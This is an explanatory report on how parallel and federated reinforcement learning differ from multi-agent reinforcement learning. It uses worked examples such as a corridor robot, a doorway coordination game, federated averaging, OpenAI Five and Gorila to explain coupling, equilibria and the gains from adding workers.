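# Parallel and federated reinforcement learning, and how they differ from multi-agent reinforcement learning

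## The basics: one agent, many workers, one policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. It tries actions, receives rewards or penalties that may arrive much later, and adjusts. Unlike supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, nobody supplies the right answer for each step, and this is the main difference between the two. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play Atari games and Go and to control robots. It often needs more experience than one machine or one institution can gather, so people divide the work in ways that depend on the problem.

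A robotics team is doing parallel reinforcement learning if it runs a thousand simulated copies of one robot, each in its own simulated room, and uses all their experience to train a single controller. A fall in one room doesn't affect the others.

Suppose ten hospitals each treat their own patients but want one shared policy for choosing treatments. No hospital has enough admissions to learn a good policy alone, and none may share its records with the others, but they can exchange updates to a model. Learning a policy this way is called federated reinforcement learning. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) motivate it with much the same example in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*.

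Cars learning to cross a junction together are an example of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Whether one car should go depends on what the other cars do, and they are deciding too. A single robot with enough time could collect all the data that the thousand copies collect, but a car cannot learn to handle this junction by practicing alone, because each car's action affects what happens to the others.

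The literature does not keep these words apart. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, use "learner" both for a machine in a cluster and for a robot in a team. Fan and colleagues call each hospital an agent. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, count federated learning as a branch of the multi-agent kind. The three cases are easier to keep straight with narrower terms:

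- An agent is a decision-maker whose actions change an environment.
- A worker is a process that runs its own copy of the environment to help train one shared policy.
- The learner is the process that turns the workers' experience into updates.
- A client is a participant in federated training, such as a hospital, that keeps its experience to itself.

### One robot in a corridor

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, uses an example small enough to check by hand. It has three positions in a line, with an exit at each end. We can picture it as a corridor with a robot in cell 1, 2 or 3. A stairwell is beyond cell 1 and a charging dock is beyond cell 3, and a run ends when the robot reaches either. Reaching the dock earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0.

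The standard formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts:

- The states, S: the three cells and the two exits.
- The actions, A: one step towards the stairs or one step towards the dock.
- The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a): the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In Murphy's version every step succeeds, so each probability is 0 or 1. If the wheels slipped one time in ten, a step from cell 2 towards cell 3 would succeed with probability 0.9 and leave the robot in place with probability 0.1.
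- The reward function, R(s, a).
- The discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The definition also assumes that the agent can observe the state. A doctor often can't observe a patient's full state, because symptoms and test results reveal only part of an illness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) suggests using a partially observable MDP for medicine.

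In these terms, the thousand simulated robots are a thousand instances of one MDP. Chen and colleagues define parallel learning this way and allow starting positions and rewards to vary between workers, as long as they come from the same distribution.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it from start to finish produces a trajectory, which is the record of states, actions and rewards from one run. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward:

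G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a robot that walks straight from cell 1 to the dock collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. Cell 2 has value 0.9 if the robot always heads for the dock, and about 0.38 if it chooses its direction by flipping a fair coin at every step.

At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so a robot in cell 2 of the corridor has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1, it can step the wrong way, turn round and still collect the full reward of 1, so it has no reason to hurry. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step, which gives a horizon of about ten steps for γ = 0.9 and about a hundred for γ = 0.99.

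Given P and R, a computer could in principle calculate the best policy without the robot ever moving. Reinforcement learning is for the usual case, in which P and R are unknown.

### Two ways to learn from a run

A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The policy has adjustable numbers θ, in practice the weights of a neural network, and the method shifts θ so that trajectories with high returns become more likely. For a batch of B trajectories the estimate is

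∇J(θ) ≈ (1/B) Σᵢ R(τᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here J(θ) is the expected return, R(τᵢ) is the return of trajectory i, and the inner sum measures how the log-probability of the actions in that trajectory changes with θ. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, and the method works without a model of the environment.

Suppose the corridor robot's policy has a single parameter, θ, and the robot steps towards the dock with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at 0, where p = 0.5, so each step towards the dock adds 0.5 to the inner sum and each step towards the stairs subtracts 0.5. The robot makes two runs from cell 2. In one, it takes two steps to the dock and gets a return of 0.9. In the other, it takes two steps to the stairs and gets a return of 0.

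∇J ≈ ½ × (0.9 × 1 + 0 × (−1)) = 0.45

With a step size of 1, θ rises from 0 to 0.45 and p from 0.5 to 0.61.

Much of parallel reinforcement learning relies on the fact that this average doesn't depend on which machine produced which run. If two workers had made one run each and reported 0.9 and 0, the learner would have computed the same 0.45.

The estimate is noisy, though. Had both runs ended at the stairs, the gradient would have been zero and the robot would have learned nothing. Fan and colleagues report that it takes on the order of 1/ε² trajectories to bring the expected squared size of the gradient down to ε, so making ε ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many runs. A common way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the state's value, from the return. This makes the gradient estimate vary less without changing its average. Methods that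 learn both a policy (the actor) and a value estimate (the critic) are called actor-critic methods.

Q-learning takes a different route. It estimates what each action is worth, and the policy follows from the estimates. Q(s, a) stands for the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

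where η is the step size and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Murphy works through the corridor with every estimate at 0, η = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first episode changes only the step that reaches the dock, from cell 3, which becomes 1. In the second episode the robot steps from cell 2 to cell 3:

Q(2, dock) ← 0 + 1 × [0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0] = 0.9

The third episode brings the same action in cell 1 to 0.81. News of the reward has travelled back one cell per episode.

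While it learns, the robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, because an action it never tries keeps its initial estimate. With a table of estimates like this one, Q-learning provably converges to the right values if the robot keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks suitably. That guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table. The network is trained on targets computed from its own estimates, and errors can compound until the estimates diverge. The deep Q-network, an influential Atari-playing system from 2015, reduced this problem by computing the targets from an older, frozen copy of the network.

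### On-policy and off-policy learning

The Q-learning update uses the estimated value of the best next action, regardless of what the robot did next, so the step (s, a, r, s′) can come from last week's policy, another robot or a human operator's log. Methods that can learn from such steps are called off-policy. They can store old steps in a replay buffer and train on each one many times.

The basic policy gradient is on-policy, meaning it needs trajectories from the current policy. In the corridor, runs gathered at p = 0.5 give the wrong average for a policy at p = 0.61, so strictly speaking each update requires new data. An algorithm can correct for this by multiplying each old trajectory's contribution by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A run of two steps to the dock would be weighted by (0.61/0.5)² ≈ 1.49, and a run of two steps to the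 stairs by (0.39/0.5)² ≈ 0.61. Over hundreds of steps, these ratios can multiply into enormous or tiny numbers, so the correction works best when the two policies are close.

Murphy lists two common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic, as on-policy and off-policy respectively. The distinction matters in practice once there are several workers, because a worker still running an old copy of the policy sends slightly off-policy data. The gap between the worker's version of the policy and the learner's is called staleness.

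### Data that changes with the policy

Reinforcement learning ordinarily has no fixed dataset to start from, because trajectories do not exist until a policy acts, and a different policy produces different ones. In supervised learning, by contrast, a photograph of a handwritten 7 stays the same whatever the classifier predicts. Starting from cell 2, the coin-flipping robot ends half of its runs at the dock. After the single update above, with p at 0.61, it ends 71 per cent of them there. If the robot always heads for the dock, it never visits cell 1 again, so its new data contains nothing about that cell. Chen and colleagues give this dependence of the data on the changing policy as one reason why distributed reinforcement learning is harder than distributed supervised learning.

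Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a large dataset gathered in advance. To improve on the recorded behaviour, the policy has to act differently from it, which leads to states where the data is thin. Levine and colleagues show how quickly the resulting errors can compound. If every state in the dataset is labelled with the best action, and a policy trained on those labels errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones, the best available bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the trainers can also run the learned policy and label the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and a 1 per cent error rate, that is 100 mistakes against 1, leaving out a constant. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimism about actions outside the dataset as the field's dominant response to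 this problem.

Levine and colleagues think it out of the question to let a partly trained policy treat patients, so hospitals may have to train on records of past treatment. This makes hospitals an awkward example for Fan and colleagues, whose algorithm has every client collect new trajectories with the current policy in each round. They also mention robots and network controllers, which fit their method better.

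### Federated averaging

The basic procedure for federated training comes from supervised learning. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging for phones, whose photos and typed messages are too private or too bulky to upload. A server sends the current model to a random selection of clients. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the new parameters, and the server averages them, weighting each client by how much data it holds. If a client with 300 examples returns 0.6 for a parameter and a client with 100 returns 0.2, the new value is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useless model, as it did when McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from different random starting points. When both began from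 the same point and trained on separate sets of 600 images, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this, since all the clients in a round begin from the model the server has just sent. It needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronised gradient descent, in which clients send updates after every step.

In the reinforcement learning version, local training means running the policy in the client's own environment. *Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) applies this to robot navigation. All clients share the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor, but each has its own transition probabilities because the layout and density of obstacles differ from site to site. The server sends θ to the clients, each client trains from θ in its own environment, and the server takes a weighted average of the results.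 A robot's next trajectories depend on the model it has just received as well as on the building it is in, whereas the photographs on a phone are the same whichever model it receives.

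## How to tell a parallel problem from a multi-agent one

A thousand robots training in a thousand simulated rooms and ten robots learning to share one warehouse can have the same system diagram, in which many robots exchange data and policies with one server. Chen and colleagues call both "distributed reinforcement learning" because they want an algorithm that reduces communication in either case. But they write a separate objective for each, and their notation makes the difference clear. They minimise losses, while the versions below use rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed.

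In parallel learning with n workers, the goal is to find the one policy π that maximises

Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sᵢ,ₜ , aᵢ,ₜ) ]

In multi-agent learning with n agents, the goal is to find the policies π₁, …, πₙ that together maximise

Σᵢ E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ , (a₁,ₜ , …, aₙ,ₜ)) ]

In the parallel objective, each state carries a worker's index. Worker 7 has its own state and action, and nothing worker 3 does appears in worker 7's part of the sum. Only the common policy links them. In the multi-agent objective, all agents share a single state, and the joint action (the list of all the agents' actions) determines both the next state and every agent's reward. Each agent also has its own policy and may have a different set of actions.

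This gives a test that requires no algebra. If one participant's acting differently at one step could change another participant's next state or reward, with everyone's policy held fixed, the problem is coupled and needs multi-agent methods. Otherwise, it is a parallel problem, or a federated one if the experience has to stay where it is.

The policies have to stay fixed because parallel workers influence one another indirectly, through the learner. When a simulated robot falls over, its data changes the shared policy, and the other robots then walk differently. An engineer could delay or switch off this influence without changing any of the environments, whereas coupling is part of the environment.

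The number of agents in one place is a poor guide to whether they are coupled. A thousand robots in one simulated hall are uncoupled if they can't collide with or sense one another. Two hospitals are uncoupled as long as each treats its own patients, but they become coupled if one diverts ambulances to the other when it fills up. Language models that edit the same files are also coupled.

### Two robots at a doorway

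Two robots face each other across a narrow doorway, and each decides at the same moment whether to enter or wait. The team scores 1 if exactly one robot enters. It scores 0 if both enter, because they jam, or if both wait. The problem is coupled because when robot A enters, the score is 1 if robot B waits and 0 if B enters.

Suppose both robots run the same policy, have the same observations, and independently enter with probability p. Exactly one enters with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.5 at p = 0.5. With two different policies, where A always enters and B always waits, the team scores 1 every time. More data can't raise the shared policy's average score above 0.5.

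If each robot instead has its own copy of the doorway and gets a reward of 1 for entering, the same policy, p = 1, is optimal for both. Every run by either robot then helps to find that policy.

The loss from sharing a policy can get much worse with more robots. In *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021) analyse a version with an even number of agents, n, who are rewarded only if the first half enters while the second half waits, or the reverse. The best shared policy achieves 2/2ⁿ of the optimum, which is a half for two robots, an eighth for four and about 0.2 per cent for ten. This result holds only if the policy cannot tell the robots apart. If its input includes a robot's number, or its distance from the door, one network can send the nearer robot through and hold the other back.

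Averaging the robots' parameters does the same damage. Suppose each robot enters with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), as in the corridor, and training has brought A to θ = 4 and B to θ = −4. A enters 98 per cent of the time and B 2 per cent, and the team scores about 0.96. A server that applies federated averaging returns θ = 0 to both, and the score drops to 0.5. If two workers were instead training in separate copies of the doorway and had reached θ = 4 and θ = 2, averaging would give both θ = 3. Each would then enter 95 per cent of the time, and little would be lost. Starting both robots from the same parameters, which made averaging work for the two digit classifiers, doesn't help at the shared doorway, because each robot's policy is good only when the other's is different.

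### An environment that changes as others learn

If robot B enters with probability q, then entering gives robot A an average reward of 1 − q and waiting gives it q. While B is cautious, with q = 0.2, A does better to enter (0.8 against 0.2). Once B has learned to enter 90 per cent of the time, A does better to wait (0.9 against 0.1). Researchers call this non-stationarity: the value of each of A's actions has changed, even though the door and the actions themselves are the same.

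Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, describe the situation formally. Fix the policies of all the agents except agent i and average over what they might do. What remains is an ordinary MDP for agent i, with transition probabilities

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = E[ P(s′ | s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)) ]

where a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and the rewards follow in the same way. They call it the induced MDP. Agent i could solve it with any single-agent method if the others stopped learning. Each time one of them updates its policy, agent i faces a new induced MDP.

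As a result, some single-agent learning tools become unreliable. Q-learning's convergence guarantee assumes that transition probabilities and rewards stay the same. Replay buffers can also hold experience that no longer reflects the environment. A step recorded while B was cautious shows a reward of 1 for entering, which A can now rarely get. Old data from a parallel worker is safer because it is still an accurate sample of the environment, even though it comes from an outdated policy.

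The simplest approach to a multi-agent problem is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. This works on some tasks, but Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how it can fail in a game very similar to the doorway example. The team scores 2 if exactly one agent enters, 0 if neither does and −1 if both do. Suppose each agent enters with probability 0.3, for an average score of 0.75. Entering is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 to either agent, and waiting is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. So both switch to always entering, and the team gets −1, the worst possible score. Each agent's change would have improved the average score if the other had kept entering with probability 0.3.

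Updating the agents one at a time avoids this. First A switches to entering, then B responds to A's new policy by waiting, and the team scores 2. Zhong and colleagues base a family of algorithms on such sequential updates and prove that, in theory, the joint return never falls from one round to the next.

In single-agent learning, a suitable cap on the size of each update guarantees steady improvement, and PPO approximates a method of this kind. The cap alone is not enough when several agents update at once. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which two agents choose numbers and the reward is their product. The agents' average choices start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. The cap lets each agent move its average by at most 1. The first agent moves up to 0.75 because the second's average is positive, while the second moves down to −0.75 because the first's was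 negative, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. If the second agent had waited for the first to finish, it would have moved up to 1.25, for an expected reward of 0.94.

Another common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a critic learns from the global state and all the agents' actions, so it can account for how the agents affect one another. After training, each agent acts on its own policy without the critic. Training requires pooling all the agents' data, which is a problem if the data is private.

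### Markov games and equilibria

The standard model of a multi-agent problem is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It keeps the states and the discount factor of an MDP, but each of the n agents has its own set of actions, Aᵢ, and its own reward function, Rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). The rewards and the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), depend on the joint action.

With one agent, the game is an MDP. If each agent has its own part of the state, and no agent's action affects another agent's part or reward, the game splits into n uncoupled MDPs.

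In a fully cooperative game, like the doorway, all the agents have the same reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. A general-sum game may mix cooperation and conflict. For example, drivers at a junction all want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first.

An MDP has an optimal policy, but in a Markov game there is generally no best policy for one agent on its own, because the value of a policy depends on what the other agents do. Yorulmaz and colleagues say this is why an equilibrium must replace the optimum.

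At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. The doorway example has three such equilibria. In two of them, one robot always enters and the other always waits, and the team scores 1. In the third, each robot enters with probability 0.5. If B does this, A scores 0.5 on average whatever it does, and the same is true for B if A does it, so neither robot can improve on half the best score by changing its policy alone. A proof that an algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium, such as the one Zhong and colleagues give for their algorithms, therefore doesn't guarantee the best result, even when all the agents share the same reward.

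A coarse correlated equilibrium allows the agents to coordinate through a shared signal. For example, a traffic light at the doorway could turn green for one robot, chosen at random each time, and red for the other. If both obey, exactly one enters and the score is always 1. A robot that ignored the light and always entered would average only 0.5, since the other robot enters half the time. The joint policy is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own instead of following the signal. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true, because no pair of independent policies reproduces the traffic light.

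The weaker concept is useful because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. Even for one-shot general-sum games, finding one is complete for the complexity class PPAD, and most computer scientists doubt an efficient algorithm exists. When the rules of the game are known, a coarse correlated equilibrium is often much easier to find, for example by linear programming.

It becomes hard again if the agents have to learn with no communication or shared signal, each from its own feedback. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can then be sure of finding an accurate coarse correlated equilibrium in discounted general-sum games, assuming that PPAD problems take close to exponential time. They also provide an algorithm whose running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. (They call such learning "radically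 uncoupled". The word refers to how the agents learn, and the game itself is still coupled.)

### More agents can mean more data

Adding workers to a parallel problem doesn't make it larger. If a robot has five actions, ten copies of it still have only those five actions to learn about in each state, and they can divide up the trials. But ten agents acting in one environment, with five actions each, have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mentions this exponential growth as one of the difficulties of multi-agent learning.

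How much it costs depends on the method. Suppose there is a simulator that can start from any state and try any joint action. The most direct method samples every combination of state, time step and joint action equally often, estimates the transition probabilities, and computes an equilibrium of the estimated game. To get within ε of an equilibrium over H steps, the known guarantee for this method requires a number of samples of the order of

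S × H⁴ × (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) / ε²

where S is now the number of states, Aᵢ is the number of actions agent i has, and logarithmic factors are left out. A more elaborate algorithm, Q-FTRL, does not sample all the joint actions evenly. It keeps choosing where to sample next, separately from each agent's point of view, and concentrates on the most informative places. It needs of the order of

S × H⁴ × (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) / ε²

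For the ten agents, the term in brackets falls from 9,765,625 to 50. For two agents it falls only from 25 to 10, so the choice of method matters much more in large groups.

The smaller figure is for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in a general-sum game, and applies to a Nash equilibrium only in a two-player zero-sum game. It also assumes a simulator that can jump to any state, which a team with real robots doesn't have. Even so, the exponential growth comes from the direct method and doesn't occur in every multi-agent problem. A proposal to train many agents together should specify which kind of method it uses.

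### Cases that look like both

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, is both parallel and multi-agent. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight over a map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system trained by self-play, with its policy controlling both teams. Many machines ran separate games and sent the data to a central pool of GPUs, which reached 1,536 at its peak. Each GPU computed a gradient from 120 samples of 16 time steps, so a full batch at the peak held nearly three million time steps.

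OpenAI used parallel workers to train OpenAI Five on a multi-agent problem. Within each game, a hero's move can kill an opponent or save a teammate, so the ten heroes are coupled. The games are uncoupled because nothing that happens in one affects the state of another. More machines produced more games per hour, but the opponent kept changing during training because it was the latest version of the same policy in 80 per cent of games and an older version in the other 20 per cent.

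The five heroes on a team also shared one set of network weights. They had almost identical observations, as the doorway robots did when they failed. The network therefore received an extra input indicating which hero it was controlling, which let the five copies act differently.

The rewards needed some care as well. To make the game zero-sum, OpenAI subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from each hero's reward. A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how far teammates shared what they earned:

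rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is hero i's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, then at τ = 0 the first hero keeps all 10, at τ = 0.5 it gets 6 and the others get 1 each, and at τ = 1 everyone gets 2. OpenAI wanted the heroes to play for the team, which means τ = 1. But Berner and colleagues found that a lower value gave less noisy gradients early in training, while the heroes were still learning to fight individually. Parallel workers don't need this setting, because one worker's reward never depends on another's skill.

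In April 2019 the system beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public. Both the match and the public games were limited to 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

Sharing weights among similar agents is common in cooperative multi-agent learning because every agent's experience then trains the same network. This makes the training code look much like parallel learning, but the agents are still coupled. Adding an identity input, as OpenAI did, solves the doorway problem but not always the others. Zhong and colleagues report that agents with different abilities or goals still interfere with one another's learning when they share a network. Sharing only among similar agents can help, but it requires knowing in advance which agents are similar. The agents that share also need the same kinds of observations and actions.

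Coupled agents can sometimes share raw experience too. In *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems* (2017), Garant, da Silva and colleagues study a network in which each agent receives tasks and either does them or forwards them to a neighbour. An agent with idle neighbours learns that forwarding works well, but its experience would mislead an agent whose neighbours are overloaded. So supervisors collect recent steps from the agents, summarise each agent's conditions, and pass experience only between agents with similar conditions. They regroup the agents as conditions change. In tests with hundreds of agents, this considerably improved performance. It helps that each agent interacts strongly with only a few others. Garant and colleagues point out that some earlier methods for sharing experience or gradients assumed that agents do not interact at all.

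A problem can also be both multi-agent and federated. The survey *Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2021) divides the field into horizontal and vertical problems, which nearly matches the division made by the coupling test. In horizontal problems, each client's actions affect only its own environment, and the clients exchange gradients or parameters to learn faster. In vertical problems, several participants act in the same environment, but each observes only part of it. By the coupling test, most of these are multi-agent problems with a privacy constraint.

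*Selfish Cooperation Towards Low-Altitude Economy* (2026) uses a Markov game to model auctions in which providers of services that use drones and other low-flying aircraft bid against each other. Each provider knows which tasks users want done and how its own earlier bids fared, but not what the others bid. The providers are coupled because a higher bid from one can make another lose the auction, and none of them will show its bids to its rivals. The paper trains them with federated reinforcement learning. In a case like this, keeping the data local keeps the bids private but leaves all the difficulties of a multi-agent problem. As the doorway example suggests, averaging the bidders' policies calls for particular care, since a good bid depends on how the others bid.

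### The dispute over names

Researchers disagree about whether federated reinforcement learning is a kind of multi-agent learning. Cheruiyot and colleagues, who think it is, divide multi-agent learning into three branches. In the federated branch, agents communicate through a centre; in the decentralised branch, they cooperate by exchanging messages with their neighbours; and in the noncooperative branch, they have different and interdependent rewards. The first two are defined mainly by who communicates with whom. In *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Samsami and Alimadad (2020) make the same distinction as the coupling test. They take multi-agent learning to mean several agents in a single shared environment, and they exclude it from their survey of parallel computing for single-agent problems.

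When "multi-agent" is used broadly, the label doesn't show whether the agents' problems are coupled, and readers can easily assume that they are when they aren't. There is still a reasonable case for the broad usage. Ten hospitals are separate organisations that make their own decisions, so "multi-agent" is a natural description. They also have to agree on what to send and when, as a team of robots does.

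Some papers describe parallel problems as multi-agent. *A Privacy-preserving Distributed Training Framework for Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has "multi-agent" in its title, but it states that, unlike in some earlier federated work, its agents do not rely on one another's actions. Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, introduce cooperative multi-agent learning as agents exploring "a shared environment", but in their formal set-up each client interacts with an independent MDP. The environment is shared only in the sense that every client's copy may follow the same rules.

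Their main result also looks like one for an uncoupled problem. It concerns regret, which is how much less total return the clients earn while learning than the best policy would have earned. When M clients with identical MDPs run T episodes each, the total regret grows in proportion to √(MT), leaving out logarithmic factors. Since there are MT episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√(MT), so four times as many clients halve it. The bound doesn't include the product of the clients' action counts. Extra clients make the problem easier here, whereas a reader who took "multi-agent" to mean coupled would expect them to make it harder.

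A paper's formal set-up is a better guide than its title. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity* (2022) gives client i its own transition probabilities, Pᵢ(s′ | s, a), which depend only on that client's state and action. The clients' environments differ, but one client's actions don't affect another's environment. If the transition probabilities or rewards depend on every agent's action, the problem is probably a Markov game.

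This report uses "multi-agent" only for coupled problems. Whether the participants may pool their raw experience is a separate matter, so there are four combinations:

| | Raw experience may be pooled | Raw experience must stay local |
|---|---|---|
| **Not coupled** | Parallel reinforcement learning: a thousand simulated robots, each in its own room | Federated reinforcement learning: ten hospitals, each treating its own patients |
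| **Coupled** | Multi-agent reinforcement learning with central training: the heroes in OpenAI Five | Multi-agent reinforcement learning with federated training: service providers that hide their bids from one another |

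## What more workers gain, and where the gain stops

The deep Q-network (DQN) needed 50 million frames to learn an Atari game, or about 38 days of play (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and Distributed Computing*). Extra workers can gather that much experience sooner. They can also make each update less noisy and give the learner more varied experience to train on. These three gains run out at different points.

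### Less waiting

Suppose a trajectory takes 100 ms to simulate and each update requires 100 trajectories. One worker takes 10 s to simulate them. A hundred workers take 100 ms, plus perhaps 20 ms to send their results and receive the new policy. The total is 0.12 s, so the speed-up is 10/0.12, or about 83.

Synchronisation leaves the speed-up from a hundred workers 17 short of the ideal 100. The size of this loss depends on how much work the workers do between exchanges. Ten workers would each run ten trajectories before exchanging results and finish in 1.02 s, a nearly perfect speed-up of 9.8. If the hundred workers exchanged results after every tenth of a trajectory, they would spend 20 ms synchronising for every 10 ms of simulation, and the speed-up would drop to 33.

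Synchronisation may also take longer as workers join. If the learner needs 4 ms to handle each worker's message, N workers take 10,000/N + 4N milliseconds to deliver the 100 trajectories. Fifty workers take 400 ms and a hundred take 500 ms, so adding the second fifty workers slows training.

### What a "speed-up" measures

The word can refer to several quantities, and extra workers affect them differently. For the first example above:

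| | 1 worker | 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 10 s | 0.12 s |
| Experience per worker | 100 trajectories | 1 trajectory |
| Total experience | 100 trajectories | 100 trajectories |
| Computer time used | 10 s | 12 s |

In experiments on parallel learning, "speed-up" usually refers to elapsed time, often the time taken to reach a fixed score. In theorems about federated learning, "linear speed-up" means that the experience needed per client falls in proportion to the number of clients. Neither implies that the workers need less experience in total. That hardly matters when a simulator can generate experience easily, but with real robots every trajectory adds wear and needs supervision, whichever robot produces it.

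### Less noise

Suppose N workers each run one trajectory with the same policy and compute a gradient estimate gᵢ from it. The estimates differ by chance, and each has variance σ². Multiplying a random quantity by 1/N multiplies its variance by 1/N², and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the average is

Var[(1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ] = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(gᵢ) = (1/N²) × Nσ² = σ²/N

A hundred workers therefore cut the variance to a hundredth and the typical error, which is its square root, to a tenth. For the coin-flipping robot that starts in cell 2 of the corridor, a single run gives a gradient estimate with a mean of 0.38 and a typical error of 0.40, so the noise is about as large as the signal. Averaging over 100 runs reduces the error to 0.04.

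One worker could get the same accuracy by collecting all 100 trajectories itself, so a team has to decide how to use its extra workers. If it keeps the batch at 100 trajectories, each update arrives sooner but is just as noisy. If it enlarges the batch in proportion to the number of workers, each update is less noisy but takes just as long.

The calculation also depends on the runs being independent. Workers that start with the same random seed may produce identical runs, and averaging those removes no noise. Even if the correlation between each pair of estimates is only 0.1, averaging over 100 workers gives a variance of 0.109σ², about the same as nine independent workers would give.

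### More varied experience

Consecutive frames of an Atari game are nearly identical. A neural network trained on them in order adjusts to the current scene and may lose what it had learned about others. DQN avoids this by drawing old steps at random from its replay buffer. Running many workers has a similar effect because at any moment they are at different points in the game. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that many workers dampen feedback loops between the policy and the data it gathers.

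How experience is split across environments can matter even when the total amount is fixed. *K-Myriad* (De Paola, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Mayor and colleagues, which found that, for the same number of samples, running more environments made better use of computing power than collecting longer stretches from each.

### From shared estimates to Gorila

In early work on parallel reinforcement learning, the workers exchanged value estimates. Kretchmar (2002) tried this on bandit problems, which have a single state and several actions with unknown average rewards, like a row of slot machines. The workers periodically shared their estimates of each action's average reward, and with more workers, they found the best action sooner. Each worker had its own copy of the environment, as Garant and colleagues note.

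When workers combine such estimates, each has to keep its own record separate from the pooled one, or they will count the same trials more than once. Suppose one worker has tried an action 10 times with an average reward of 0.6, and another has tried it 30 times with an average of 0.4. The combined estimate is 0.45 from 40 trials. If both workers then record those 40 trials as their own and exchange again, they will count 80 trials where only 40 took place.

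Grounds and Kudenko (2007), in *Parallel Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, argued that earlier analyses had usually ignored communication overhead. They ran up to 16 workers on a cluster of Linux computers, each learning a value function in its own simulation. To save bandwidth, a worker sent only the weights that had changed most since its last message. If the receiver had already moved a weight in the same direction, it kept the larger of the two changes. Adding them would overshoot, since two workers that had each learned to raise a weight by 1 would raise it by 2. Eight or 16 workers learned much faster than one, but the speed-up was less than linear, mainly because they had to exchange so much information.

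Gorila, a system from Google DeepMind, applied parallel learning to DQN on a far larger scale. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes 100 workers, each with its own copy of the game, its own replay memory and its own learner. Each learner sampled old steps from its memory, computed a gradient and sent it to a parameter server, which stored the shared network across 31 machines. The server applied the gradients as they arrived, and workers fetched the latest network before acting.

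Nair and colleagues trained Gorila for up to 6 days per game and compared it with DQN trained on one GPU for 12 to 14 days. Gorila scored higher in 41 of 49 games when play began from positions reached by a human professional, and in 31 when play began from the normal start. It passed DQN's best score in 38 games within 36 hours, about an eighth or a ninth of DQN's training time.

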